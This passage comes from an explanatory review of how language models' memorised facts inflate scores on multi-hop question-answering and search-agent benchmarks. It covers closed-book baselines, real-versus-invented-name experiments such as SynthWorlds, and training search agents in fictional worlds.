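(S − F) / (1 − F) = (0.86 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.58

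So a score of 86% is consistent with failing on two-fifths of the questions for which the model needed the documents.

A model's closed-book score does not depend on the size of the corpus. *Hi-Q* tested several search methods with GPT-4o-mini over HotpotQA's 5.2 million passages. Its own method, which splits a question only when the retrieved passages fail to answer it, reached an F1 of 69.9. The closed-book score of 39.7 is more than half of that. Self-Ask, an older method in which the model poses its own follow-up questions, scored 37.5, slightly below the closed-book score. A third system, which explores the corpus by writing code, scored 41.1 even though its top five results contained only 26% of the gold passages. Its score is only 1.4 points above the closed-book score, so it is little evidence of successful searching.

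A model can also use what it remembers to decide what to search for. When GPT-5 rewrote sub-questions in the same study, it often filled in bridge entities that no search had returned. For the question about Erik Hort's birthplace, a model that remembers he was born in Montebello can search for the town without first looking up where he was born.

*Hi-Q* argues that memory should affect every method about equally, because all its main comparisons use GPT-4o-mini. This is reasonable for comparing methods within one paper, but not for comparing papers that use different models. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used one model to write the answers for all the search agents it compared. Without documents, a DeepSeek model got an exact match on 36.7% of the 3,869 test questions and Qwen3-32B on 18.6%. The study chose Qwen3-32B so that a right answer would more often mean that the agent had found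 the evidence, though 18.6% is still a substantial share to answer without documents.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows works only partly. With no documents and an instruction to use only the supplied text, GPT-5-mini answered none of the 100 HotpotQA questions. When Chen, Bilal and colleagues gave it search results with the same instruction, it correctly answered 34 questions for which the search had missed some of the evidence. For 8 of them, the answer appeared nowhere in the retrieved text. One question was about the narrator of a 26-episode series featuring a British museum, and the model named Michael Redgrave without receiving any of the four annotated pieces of evidence. The paper attributes the other 26 to shortcuts, because the retrieved text contained the answer, but the model may have filled in a missing link from memory in some of those too.

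Another remedy is to keep only questions that a strong model gets wrong, as *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does with Qwen2.5-72B. But this removes only the questions that the chosen model can answer. GPT-5-mini answered none of 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol answered most of the questions in Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' smaller, better-documented set from memory.

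*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that the usual contamination checks look for copies of the benchmark in the training data, so they miss facts that a model learned from ordinary web pages. An agent searching the live web may also find the benchmark's answers there. *Glasseek* (2026) calls this external leakage and distinguishes it from internal leakage, which happens through training. Blocking known sources of leaked answers reduces external leakage but does not change what the model remembers.

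### The same questions with invented names

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, measured the effect of memory by building two versions of the same small world, one with real names and one with invented names. They worked as follows:

1. They sampled a connected set of facts from Wikidata.
2. They gave every named entity an invented name of the same type and moved all dates by 39 years. Related names stay related, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.
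3. A language model wrote an article about each entity from the invented facts. Starting with the invented version kept the model from adding things it knew.
4. They put the real names and dates back to produce the second version, with otherwise nearly identical sentences.
5. They told a model that the names had been changed and asked it to identify the entity behind each invented article. They dropped every article it got right.

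Each version has 6,290 articles and 1,200 questions of two to four steps, built the same way as MuSiQue's. One question asks who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The city is Vancouver and the answer is George Vancouver. In the invented version, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, which is named after Altheon Metronis.

The table shows answer F1 for two of the models. With documents supplied, the model received ten articles, including all the gold ones. The stepwise method is IRCoT.

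| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Stepwise search | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |

With documents supplied, the models did slightly better on invented names than on real ones, and two open-weight OpenAI models did better by 9 and 10 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that what a model remembers can interfere with what it reads. Scoring may also contribute, since a real person or country often has several names and an invented one has only one.

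Memory therefore did not raise these few-document scores. A model that can read the supplied articles gets the answer whether or not it already knew it. But the score on real names is weaker evidence that the model connected the facts, because it could have answered some of the questions from memory. Tao and colleagues' experiment on MuSiQue is consistent with this, since inventing names barely changed accuracy but made models depend much more on the supplied text. Memory probably raises few-document scores more for models that read less well, because they can fall back on it when they misread.

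Memory matters much more when the model has to search. GPT-5-mini's score fell by 38 points on real names and 66 on invented ones when it had to find the documents with a single search instead of being given them. When the search misses an article, the model can often recall the missing fact if the names are real, but it usually answers incorrectly if they are invented.

The accounting identity gives a rough idea of how often. If GPT-5-mini scores zero on invented questions whenever evidence is missing, its 24.4 implies that the search found everything for about 27% of them. With the same share for the real version,

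a0 = (49.8 − 0.27 × 88.1) / 0.73 ≈ 36

The 25-point gap probably somewhat overstates the effect of the answering model's memory, because the search also worked better on real names. It returned 56% of the gold articles in its top five results for real names, compared with 45% for invented names. The retriever, HippoRAG 2, relies on a language model, so its memory may also contribute to the gap.

Stepwise search narrowed the gap in scores between real and invented names but did not close it. It raised GPT-5-mini's score by 14 points on invented names and 5 points on real ones. The corpus of 6,290 articles is much smaller than Wikipedia, so these results don't show how the gap would change with a larger corpus.

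In a second task, an agent had to travel from one article to another by clicking links. GPT-5-mini reached the target 52% of the time with real names and 31% with invented ones, although it could read each page in full. Before any page had mentioned Belgium, an agent looking for the Brussels metropolitan area in the real-name version reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and that its article would probably link to Belgian topics.

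### Training agents in fictional worlds

Training an agent on real questions may teach it to rely on facts it already knows, if those facts let it succeed without searching well. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained four small open-weight models to search in worlds that contain no real facts. Rules generate the people, their family ties and friendships, and a templated article about each person. A typical question asks for the sister of the friend of Alice's parent. Questions can have up to seven such steps, and a program works out the correct answers. The reward is based on the F1 of the agent's final answer.

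The agents then searched the paragraphs that come with several benchmarks. The table shows answer F1 before and after training on about 55,000 fictional questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 to 60.9 | 44.2 to 64.1 | 36.1 to 47.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 to 56.4 | 29.1 to 66.7 | 21.8 to 42.3 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 to 39.4 | 24.5 to 44.7 | 17.9 to 27.2 |
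| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 to 34.6 | 23.6 to 39.1 | 17.3 to 26.7 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 9.9 to 34.2 | 15.6 to 40.6 | 10.3 to 18.3 |

The training contained no new facts about the world, so the agents' gains on HotpotQA and the other Wikipedia benchmarks must come from learning to search better, to use what they found, or to give answers in the expected form.

Kabra and colleagues also trained the same models on an equal number of real questions, from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, training on real questions gave better results on the three older benchmarks, with an average F1 of 56.7 against 52.2. Training on fictional questions gave better results on SynthWorlds and on FRAMES, a harder benchmark whose questions draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. The gap between the model's scores on questions with real names and questions with invented names was 8 points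 before training, 11 after training on real questions, and 0 after training on fictional ones.

The paper attributes the wider gap to agents using memorised facts as a shortcut when they train on real data. The retrieval collapse that Han and colleagues observed is an extreme case of this. But the evidence that training on fictional data closes the gap comes mainly from the Qwen models. In the table, Phi-4-mini's gap went from 7.0 points to 8.4, a change small enough to be noise. None of the trained models has more than 7 billion parameters, and larger models have memorised more facts.

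The advantage of real training data on the older benchmarks may come partly from facts the agents learned from the training questions. The agents also practised on HotpotQA's style of question and short answer, which could have helped too.

### Is memory part of the ability?

One can reply that knowledge is part of what makes a system good at answering questions. People ask about the real world, and someone who wants to know which county Montebello is in doesn't care whether the model looked it up. Expert searchers also use background knowledge to decide where to look. On this view, the score on questions with real names is the one that matters, and invented names test a situation that users never face.

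The reply holds for questions on well-known topics, but people often search because the answer is new, obscure or private, and in those cases memory helps little or misleads. When Lin and colleagues asked for the latest film that Denis Villeneuve had been involved in, the two models trained on data from 2023 named *Dune* (2021), while the newer model named *Dune: Part Two* (2024). In tests by Chen, Bilal and colleagues, GPT-5-mini with web search correctly answered 86% of HotpotQA questions but only 19% of simple lookups in the financial filings of small companies. Memory was not the only difference, because the web often had conflicting figures for the same company. Still, the high HotpotQA score was a poor guide to how the system would do on the filings.

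A remembered answer may be useful, but it doesn't show that the model can connect two facts it has just read. A high score on questions that models can answer from memory therefore doesn't by itself show multi-hop reasoning.

### What invented worlds leave out

Invented names prevent some legitimate inferences as well as the recall of memorised facts. A reader can reasonably guess that someone with a Japanese name was born in Japan, but Gu and colleagues deliberately avoid names that would allow this guess. Low scores on invented names may therefore partly reflect the loss of clues that a good reasoner would use.

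The writing is also less natural. The SynthWorlds article on the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg is largely a list of awards and nominations, because a model wrote it from a list of facts. Both versions share this text, so its style can't explain the gap between their scores, but scores on either version may not carry over to ordinary prose. The articles in PhantomEnvironments are even less natural, since they all come from templates and describe only people.

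A corpus of invented entities may also contain fewer plausible wrong matches. An invented name such as Metronis, unlike Montebello, probably refers to only one thing in the corpus, so once an agent learns the name, its next search is probably easier than it would be on Wikipedia.

Questions about fictional worlds can also have shortcuts. When Kabra and colleagues added conditions to their questions, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading", the agents learned to send the whole question to the search engine as a single query instead of splitting it into steps. The rare details in the question were enough to find the gold articles. These agents did worse on the real benchmarks.
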